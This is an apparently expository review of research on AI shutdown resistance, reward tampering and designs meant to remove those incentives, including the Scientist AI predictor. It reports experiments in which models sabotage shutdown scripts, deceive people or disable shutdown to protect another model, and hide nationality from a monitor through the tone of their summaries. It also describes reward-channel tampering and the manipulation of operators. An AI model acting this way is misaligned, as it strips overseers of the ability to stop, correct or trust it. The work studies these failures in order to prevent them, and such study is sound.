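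Thornley proves three theorems that don't require the agent to maximise expected reward. Under fairly weak conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Agents patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices now to control the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. The theorems apply to agents that already have preferences and do not explain how training would produce those preferences. They do show why compensating a system for accepting shutdown is delicate, since an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes stops being indifferent if either improves slightly.

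The agent also has to believe the promise. Suppose the operators offer a reward of 1 at every step after shutdown, and the patient agent is 99% sure that they will keep their word. The offer is then worth 99 to it. Securing the reward channel for itself with a 99.9% chance of success would be worth 99.9, so a strict maximiser would do that instead. As Cohen argued, such an agent always gains something from making its reward safer. Capping the reward at 1 doesn't change this, because the agent can always become more certain of receiving it.

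This reply applies only to an agent that is almost sure to win. An agent with a 5% risk of losing everything would value the attempt at 95 and take the offer. A credible promise could therefore restrain a moderately capable reward-seeker, but it might not restrain one that could overpower its operators at almost no risk.

Training might also produce a system that stops caring about reward above some level. Many training methods limit how much one update can change the policy, so extremely high rewards have little extra effect, and Mallen suggests that this could favour such a system. Suppose the system values any total above 50 the same as 50. Honest work that earns 60 is then worth 50 to it, while tampering at a 5% risk is worth only 47.5. But if there is a 10% chance that the operators switch it off at the start, honest work is worth only 45, and tampering becomes the better plan because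 it makes the system more certain of getting the 50.

### Theorems about trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from a weaker assumption about what the agent wants. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the coin-collecting agent, these include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They assume training picks one of these reward functions at random. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training.

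The proof swaps rewards between states. It starts with a goal under which shutting down is best. The agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but it may be able to return to other states repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these states puts the high reward on a state the agent can revisit, so staying on becomes best. The agent never visited either state in training, so the swap doesn't change its behaviour there, and the new goal is as likely as the old one. If n different states can be swapped with the shutdown state in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when n is nine.

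The horizon matters here too. A state counts toward n only if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1, the single visit that shutdown allows. Suppose the agent would first reach a state ten steps later than it could shut down, and could return to it every ten steps after that. The discounted number of visits is about 9.5 with γ = 0.99, so the state counts, but about 0.54 with γ = 0.9, so it doesn't.

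Krakovna and Kramar explicitly make several simplifying assumptions. They assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random, the discount factor is high, no reward is negative, and the agent can't reach any state it encountered in training. Their result doesn't require the agent to want reward for its own sake, so if these assumptions hold, agents would tend to avoid shutdown even if Turner is right that training rarely makes reward the goal.

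The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against the assumption that the model chooses at random. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away. Trained networks also apply what they have learned to similar cases, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings is more likely to honour one in a new setting than if it chose at random. This seems a strong objection to the 90% figure. The objection leaves open what a model would do if its training contained few such requests, which Thorstad grants is a reasonable worry.

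Krakovna and Kramar built on theorems that Turner and colleagues had published in 2021, before Turner argued that reward is not the goal of trained systems. Those theorems show that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown closes them all. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will choose. If most agents really would enter, developers could easily use Dreamland to get rid of them.

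Thorstad also objects that these theorems concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that an agent would disempower humanity, one has to show that its other goals would not stop it.

Thorstad's objection to Thornley is similar. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes of staying on and shutting down before anybody has asked it to shut down. A request could change the comparison, either because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes or because an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would do great harm. In the same way, Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to.

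These objections have less force against a system that wants only reward. Its goal is known, so nobody needs to draw one at random or count states, and it has no other goals to restrain it. It would take a shutdown request mainly as a sign that its reward was about to stop, or perhaps that a grader would reward compliance. The argument that it would resist then depends on how far ahead it seeks reward and how likely resistance is to succeed. Thorstad's objections do apply to the mixed systems that training seems more likely to produce, in which a desire for reward competes with a learned habit of doing what people ask.

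### Models told to stop in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance, which Thorstad describes in detail, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

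Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Palisade Research, where Schlatter's team works, tried the same idea with a robot in February 2026. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

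*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that the models may not have known which instruction took priority. In its version of the experiment, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so complying with the shutdown meant failing the task. Even looking around the file system before complying counted as a failure to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without a warning and in 84% when the prompt said in advance that it should allow a shutdown. It complied in 100% when the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply.

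Gemini's compliance stayed at 100% when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same prompts eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. When the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models always complied. Google DeepMind concludes that the setting offers little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though it doesn't rule out a mild one. Gemini also often generated text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

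A commenter on the post objected that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that an explicit instruction can outweigh a model's reasoning that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but the reasoning remains, and longer training on long tasks may strengthen it. A member of the team replied that a motive to finish the current task is much narrower than a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the narrow motive explains all the results. The commenter thought the narrow motive was already worrying, since a more capable system could apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

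### Verified requests

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues removed one source of ambiguity by letting models check who had sent a shutdown request. They inserted the request into recordings of agents at work and asked a model what it would do next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first verify the request's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark and 1.4% on real conversations between developers and coding agents.

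They also ran a smaller set of tests in which models had no means of verification, and planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents read, where stopping was the wrong response. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 follow.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
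| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about where the requests came from. Caution doesn't explain all of it, because 61% of the failures in the developers' conversations came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those failures made up less than 1% of all the tests in that set.

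When models gave a reason for carrying on, they often doubted the request, put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues do not treat these statements as proof of motive. They also note that an agent that manipulated its operators into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. Bengio and colleagues expect a capable reward-seeker to act early in this way.

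### Whether reward was the motive

Reward-seeking would explain many of these results, but none of the experiments shows that it caused the models to resist. A model trained on tasks with checkable answers might behave as if a hidden grader would score its work, and an unfinished set of maths problems would score badly. A clear statement that shutdown takes priority would change what the model could expect such a grader to reward. But a model that only wanted to finish its task, or one that followed instructions but could not tell which took priority, would behave in the same way. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on how to investigate such cases, makes the general point that worrying behaviour alone does not establish misalignment, because confusion can also produce it.

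The results are more informative about the models' time horizon. If the models were seeking reward, they seem to have sought it only for the current task, since they complied once they had submitted their answers. A system that wanted reward over the long run, or influence after release, should have objected to being wiped and replaced. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did not object, although they may not have believed the threat.

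Fortune (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by reward. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task whose completion would shut down another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, in some cases by deceiving people or disabling the shutdown. A grader scoring the assigned task would presumably have rewarded them for completing it.

A more direct test would use the method that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, and lead another to believe that it rewards shutting down promptly. They would then interrupt both. If only the first copy resisted, its belief about the grader would be the likely cause. To test for the long-run motive that Bengio and Cohen describe, the researchers would also have to interrupt the models after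 the grader had finished scoring.

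## Agents designed without the incentive

The five premises describe an agent that has a long horizon and pursues whatever its reward channel delivers. Even if a capable agent of this kind would be dangerous, developers could still try to build agents for which one of the premises is false. When the University of Oxford publicised the 2022 paper, Cohen asked whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid its assumptions. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons, imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behaviour as possible approaches, along with their concerns about them.

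### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse reward tampering with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each action, state of the world and reward, and arrows showing which nodes can affect which. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence something if it can do so and would get more reward as a result. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to influence the thing, however intelligent it is. The agent may still have no reason to when a path exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

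In the world of rocks and diamonds, two kinds of path lead from an action to later reward:

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

action → settings of the reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first path. The second is reward-function tampering. To remove it, Everitt and colleagues change what the agent maximises, using an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Let S be the state of the world and Θ the settings of the reward function. At step k, a standard agent plans to maximise

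R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

A current-reward-function agent scores every future state with the settings in force now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The agent can still change the later settings, but they no longer appear in its sum. Suppose a grid has one diamond and two rocks, with the correct settings of +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock.

| Plan | Reward per step, by the settings at that time | Reward per step, by today's settings |
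|---|---|---|
| Push only the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Switch the rock setting to +1, then push in everything | 3 | −1 |

The standard agent tampers and gets a reward of 3. The other agent could step on the same tiles, but each rock counts against it under the current settings, so it gains nothing by doing so.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid where the agent could change the reward function by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward. The current-reward-function agent left the words alone and did much better at gathering diamonds.

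The case is harder when the settings wrongly reward rocks at first and a user will correct them if the character walks past. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects that a correction would make it stop gathering rocks, it avoids the user and keeps the wrong settings. If it plans as though it will always follow today's settings, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that the first design is useful for protecting a good reward function from accidents, and the second for letting people correct a bad one.

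Part of premise 4 does not hold for either version, because neither pursues whatever the channel will deliver. The proof also assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the settings, for example, an agent might change its own to persuade the others that it would cooperate.

Cohen points out a further weakness in agents that ignore possible interruptions when they plan. An agent that never expects anyone to press its off switch has no reason to guard the switch. But it might start a second program to carry out its plan, which would keep running after people switched the agent off. The second version above might avoid its user's corrections in the same way without intending to.

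### Why false inputs need a separate remedy

Judging by today's reward function does not remove the incentive for the character to stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, because today's function would already count the pictures as diamonds. Cohen therefore objects that a current-reward-function agent would still seek power, to control the input to its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's remedy, which applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world rather than to the camera image. If the agent covers its own lens, its beliefs still record that it did so and that the diamonds haven't moved. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The grid meets the second condition because the lens starts clean and the agent can clear it. Keeping track of the real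 diamonds therefore helps a model predict future images.

Cohen replies that the remedy works only if designers supply a perfect model of the world by hand, which they cannot do. This objection seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model. But someone still has to determine whether the task is done from the internal state of a learned network. If the reward function wrongly counts some of those states as success, the agent has an incentive to reach them.

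The diagrams also show only what an objective gives an agent reason to do. Everitt and colleagues do not address whether training would produce an agent with that objective, so their result, like premises 1 to 3, is about optimal behaviour.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

Short-horizon designs do not satisfy premise 3, which requires reward to count over a long period. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, and the operator enters the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0 reward. The agent chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until that reward is final, so power outside the room is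 of no use to it.

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this argument. The agent might suspect, as in the proximal hypothesis, that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then persuade the operator to start a process in the outside world that would later alter the memory.

The proposed solution makes the agent favour models of the world that need little working memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β below 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The safety theorem assumes that an accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks how actions in the room affect later events outside. Under that assumption, lowering β can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models arbitrarily close to 1.

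The guarantee applies only in the long run, and no real computer could run the agent. For the agent's early life, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that it would learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knew enough to plan for the world outside. They accept that it would try to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they were correct. It might threaten harm outside the room, but it would need the operator to carry out the threat, and the operator could choose not to.

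Cohen's main concern about short horizons is that many developers will want agents that plan over long periods, and few will go to the trouble of sealing a person in a room. A short-horizon agent can still propose a long project for people to carry out, but they have to judge the proposal first.

### Human approval instead of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build that judgement into training. Their method replaces the later rewards in the usual sum with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

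score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Later events do not affect the score, so an early step that sabotages a later check earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

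One experiment tests for tampering. An agent in a grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, where a camera detects the box and ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for every other step. An agent with a long enough horizon blocks the camera with one box and then gets both into the hole. An agent with a one-step horizon delivers one box and stops. The one-step agent's approval scores came from a policy already known to behave well, so the result shows that the method can work with good oversight, but not that people could provide that oversight.

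The other two experiments used a Gemini language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't seen.

In the other, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, but not under the new method, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not notice. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the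 task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The drawback is that the agent learns only long-term strategies that look good to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Their agent would probably never have learned it. The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

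Cohen had earlier criticised the general idea of telling an agent how valuable its actions are. He argued that such an agent would do roughly what a person considered most promising, so it would be no more capable than a system that imitates a careful person. Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method can outperform imitation. This is plausible, because people can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of.

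Training with a short horizon may also fail to produce a short-sighted network. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that such training might still produce a deceptive agent. Farquhar and colleagues similarly claim only that their method removes an incentive created by reinforcement learning, since a model might have acquired a tendency to cheat in some other way.

### Staying close to human behaviour

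DeepSeek's training formula penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and many developers do something similar. If the reference imitates people, the penalty should discourage actions that no person would take. Such an agent no longer chooses actions purely for the reward it expects, as premise 4 assumes. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence between the agent's policy π and the reference policy β:

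KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / β(a) )

The sum runs over the possible actions a. If the reference takes an action with probability 1 in 22,000 and the agent takes it every time, the divergence is log 22,000, or about 10 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this protection fails for very capable agents when the reference only approximates human behaviour. A careful imitator has no data on what people would do in some new situations, so it must give some probability to many things they would never do. It gives more probability to behaviour with a short description, and "maximise reward from now on" has a very short one. Suppose the rule "after this new event, maximise reward" takes 20 extra bits to describe, so the imitator gives it a probability of about one in a million. An agent that waits for the event and then adopts the rule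 increases its KL divergence from the imitator by only about 14 nats, however long it follows the rule. Training the imitator on more human data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher. Its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, and it could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used up much of the limit early by switching to silence, and staying silent then added little divergence. Another language model judged the original teacher better than this version in 88.7% of comparisons. Silence is far from a takeover,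 and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the whole theory, but the experiment shows how an agent can change its behaviour completely while staying within a small limit on divergence.

A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor, also departs from premise 4. It ranks the actions a person might take and chooses at random from, say, the best 1%, so no action is more than 100 times as likely as it would be for the person. If the person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the quantiliser does it at most once in 10,000. Cohen considers the idea potentially promising and recommended Taylor's paper in an interview with Hear This Idea, but he has two concerns. Choosing among things people might do could limit the agent's ability, and a quantiliser that relies on an uncertain imitator can exploit the imitator's uncertainty just as the teacher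 did. Staying closer to human behaviour reduces the second problem but makes the first worse.

### Pessimism about what might happen

Cohen and colleagues would instead make the imitator pessimistic. It considers every model of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help.

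If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. It therefore gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, and no agent with a finite drift budget can take such an action. Cohen and colleagues summarise the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Nobody yet knows how to run this imitator on a real computer, and staying close to human behaviour might limit how far the agent could surpass people. The agent also sometimes has to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite sum, so the requests must become rare, though they may never end. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for instance, the sum of the cubes would be finite, and the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

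Pessimism can also apply to reward. In the magic-box example, suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the box would show 0.4 if the agent held a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

| Action | Reward if the box determines it | Reward if the camera image determines it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Covering the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent that judges actions by the worst plausible case keeps working and never runs the test that would show it how to tamper with its reward. Cohen's own pessimistic agent therefore does not meet his second assumption, that an advanced agent tests whatever is worth testing. This protection lasts only while the agent finds it plausible that the box determines the reward. If someone else covered the camera and the reward rose to 1, covering it would look best even in the worst case. If the agent considers many models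 plausible, at least one may predict disaster for almost any new action, and the agent would then do very little without a person to guide it.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell shares much of Cohen and Bengio's concern. He co-authored the 2024 paper on imitation with both of them, but he favours assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants and only the person knows what that is. The machine treats what the person says and does, and any reward signal, only as evidence of what the person wants. The part of premise 4 that makes the signal itself the goal therefore does not apply to this design.

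Uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the user knows which is true and can switch the machine off, letting the user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine loses this reason if it becomes certain of the action's value or thinks the user is often wrong.

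Everitt and colleagues use a diagram to show that, under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, such an agent's only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make the information more useful. In the rocks and diamonds grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. An agent that wants more information can still cause harm, for example by forcibly interrogating people about their preferences.

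Cohen argues that changing the type of evidence does not solve the main problem. An agent that learns its goal from a person's choices may consider the hypothesis that the goal is whatever the keyboard records, and then take control of the keyboard. The best reply is that designers can rule out this hypothesis in advance by specifying that the records are only evidence of what the person wants. But the agent never directly observes what the person wants, so it cannot learn from data how the records relate to it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designers must specify this relation themselves. If the designers specify it incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or trust evidence that it has corrupted.

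Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Cohen regards this as one of the more promising designs. Because the safe policy never covers the camera, the agent can't find out whether the box or the camera image determines its reward. In his view, a capable enough agent would pursue both, guarding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it while also putting vast resources into improving the world as far as the box could measure.

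### What the reward argument rules out

If its premises hold, the argument from reward rules out building an extremely capable agent that pursues whatever its reward channel delivers over a long horizon with no other restraint, but it does not rule out agents in general. Bengio and colleagues' broader argument about self-preservation is a serious objection to a current-reward-function agent with a long horizon, which might leave its reward function alone but still resist shutdown. That argument has much less force against an agent whose goal expires when a door opens, or one that can't do anything a person would never do.

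Bengio co-authored the 2024 paper, which describes its pessimistic design as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". His case for preferring predictors therefore also requires that developers can make a very capable predictor safe more reliably than they can make any of these agents safe at a similar level of usefulness. The agents' limitations give this some support, because the strongest guarantees apply to idealised systems that no computer can run, and the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on real models depends on an overseer's judgement. But the comparison also depends on how hard the predictor is to build. The pessimistic agent already needs a predictor of human behaviour that represents its own uncertainty, and Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors say that nobody has found a practical way to build one.

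## The Scientist AI design

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic AI system with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They based the design on an idealised scientist and expected people to use it for research, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and building more capable AI safely.

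The 2025 paper contains no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics. In this version the theories are causal models, which are in effect computer programs that describe how some facts depend on others. A neural network called the Predictor gives the probabilities. A second trained model, the Explainer, suggests possible explanations for the evidence.

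### Why not use a language model

A language model that has only been pretrained is already a kind of predictor, trained without rewards and, by the 2025 paper's definitions, without goals. Bengio and colleagues still don't consider it a safe starting point, because it predicts what people would write, and people write in pursuit of goals. Suppose a scaffold's prompt describes such a model as an office assistant due to be replaced on Friday, and the scaffold can send the emails it writes. The model continues the text as a person in that position might, perhaps by pleading or making threats. When the scaffold sends the result, the model has tried to stay in operation even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

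Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect from the system's outputs. In their 2025 paper, they argue that ordinary human motives could be dangerous in a machine. An AI that only imitated human thinking could still run many copies of itself in parallel and exchange information much faster than people do, so a normal human instinct for self-preservation might be enough to cause serious harm.

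Cohen, a co-author of both papers, seems less worried about imitation. In 2025 he and Hutter published the article *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*. The positions are compatible if imitation can produce a harmful system but probably not one that ends human control. The difference still affects how much safer the new design would be than a plain pretrained model.

Imitation also causes a problem unrelated to goals. A model trained on thousands of press releases learns that "safe" often follows "The product is". This may predict the text very well, but it is very weak evidence that the product is safe.

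### What the dataset records

The first stage of the Scientist AI pipeline rewrites its sources as statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues call this epistemic contextualisation. For example, if a press release from Company X dated 3 March 2026 contains the sentence "The product is safe," the pipeline records that Company X said so in a press release on that date, which is true whether or not the product is safe. This kind of record is called a communication act. The other kind, a factual observation, covers only direct measurements, the results of computations that someone has run, and proven statements. Most ordinary sources become communication acts by default.

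| Source | Record in the dataset | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| "The product is safe", in a press release | Company X said on 3 March 2026 that the product is safe | The product is safe |
| An instrument reading of 12 mg of lead per kg | The instrument read 12 mg per kg | None needed for the reading itself |
| "Red is the best colour", in a chat | Person A wrote this on a certain date | Person A prefers red |
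| "Hello!", in a chat | Person B wrote this on a certain date | None, since a greeting is neither true nor false |

The dataset doesn't record whether the product is safe, so "the product is safe" becomes a hidden true-or-false variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. The design requires this for every reported claim. When someone asserts something, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason they asserted it.

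Mislabelling a claim as a fact could be serious. If the pipeline recorded "The product is safe" as a factual observation, the correct probability of safety given the dataset would be 100%, no matter how many injuries other records described. Labelling statements as communication acts by default guards against this, but it also means that some well-established facts are treated only as claims someone made.

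### The Bayesian posterior

The target for every answer is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that a statement is true, given some initial degree of belief and all the evidence, with each piece of evidence weighted by how much better one possibility explains it than the other. In symbols,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data.

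Suppose 80% of products like Company X's are safe. The company wants to sell its product, so it would call it safe with probability 95% if it were safe and 80% if it weren't. A press release calling the product safe therefore multiplies the 4 to 1 odds of safety by 0.95/0.80, which raises the probability only from 80% to 83%. A laboratory then finds a contaminant, which has a 5% chance of happening if the product is safe and a 60% chance if it isn't. This divides the odds by 12 and lowers the probability of safety to 28%.

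The same evidence also gives a probability that Company X will call the product safe again next month, which is 84% if the company's habits haven't changed. An imitator is built to estimate this probability, even when the user wants to know whether the product is safe. The Scientist AI treats "The product is safe" and "Company X says that the product is safe" as separate variables, so the user can ask about either.

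The prior favours causal models with short descriptions, much as Hutter's theory of ideal agents does. There are too many possible models to calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call its answers honest in the sense that they depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, not on the effects the answers would have. An honest answer can still be wrong. If every laboratory had missed the contaminant, the Predictor's answer would probably omit it too. Bengio and colleagues also do not promise that the system would converge on the truth about moral questions.

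It is harder to make sure that a hidden variable means what its words mean. The dataset never gives the correct value for most of these variables, so the network could use "The product is safe" to stand for "people generally say that the product is safe". Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. A single fact about contamination could account for the laboratory's reading, complaints in several languages and a later recall, whereas public opinion would leave some of these unexplained.

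That seems plausible for contaminants, which instruments can measure, but less so for a politician's motives, where nearly all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption for developers to test. They suggest checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether the Predictor distinguishes a claim from a report of that claim.

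### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast, intuitive human thinking, and warn that such answers may be inconsistent with one another. For a slower answer, the Explainer proposes other relevant statements, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities.

For the product, the Explainer might propose "The laboratory tested a genuine sample". The Predictor might think this 90% likely, and put the chance that the product is safe at 22% if the sample was genuine. If it wasn't, the laboratory's result is irrelevant and the chance goes back to 83%. The combined answer is

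0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28

Many such statements produce too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some combinations and averages the results. It can also show the user the statements it relied on, so someone who doubted the 28% would know to check where the laboratory got its sample.

During training, the Explainer also has to propose whether each claim reported in a record is true, so the Predictor gets practice estimating truth even in fields where the dataset contains few direct measurements.

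The Explainer only suggests what to consider, and the Predictor assigns all the probabilities. If the Predictor's quick answer was 60% and its slower one 28%, at least one would be wrong, and the training objective penalises such inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues argue that the objective would therefore penalise a persuasive explanation that didn't support its conclusion. But consistency is a limited check, because the Predictor evaluates every step itself. If it overestimated the reliability of laboratories in general, its quick and slow answers could agree and both be wrong.

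### Training without feedback from the world

Each training run uses a dataset fixed in advance and adjusts the Predictor to reduce an objective J, which is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the objective, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what happens in the world after someone deploys an answer. This rule applies whether developers observe those effects, predict them or only hope for them.

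For example, a company would break the rule if it released two versions of the Predictor and kept the one whose users were happier. It would also break the rule if it kept the version whose forecasts came true more often after release, because a version could do well by influencing the events it forecast.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. The training program can include a question about how publishing the 28% figure would affect sales, and score the answer by its distance from the posterior. But it can't score 28% higher than another figure because of its effect on sales. If sales fall after publication, developers may add the fall as an ordinary observation, but only to a larger dataset for a later training run.

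Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which uses relabelled futures. Imagine a fair coin that someone will toss after deployment, and let σ swap heads and tails in every possible future while leaving the past alone. Write σQ for a predictor that answers questions about heads in the way Q answers the matching questions about tails. A consequence-invariant objective satisfies

J(Q) = J(σQ)

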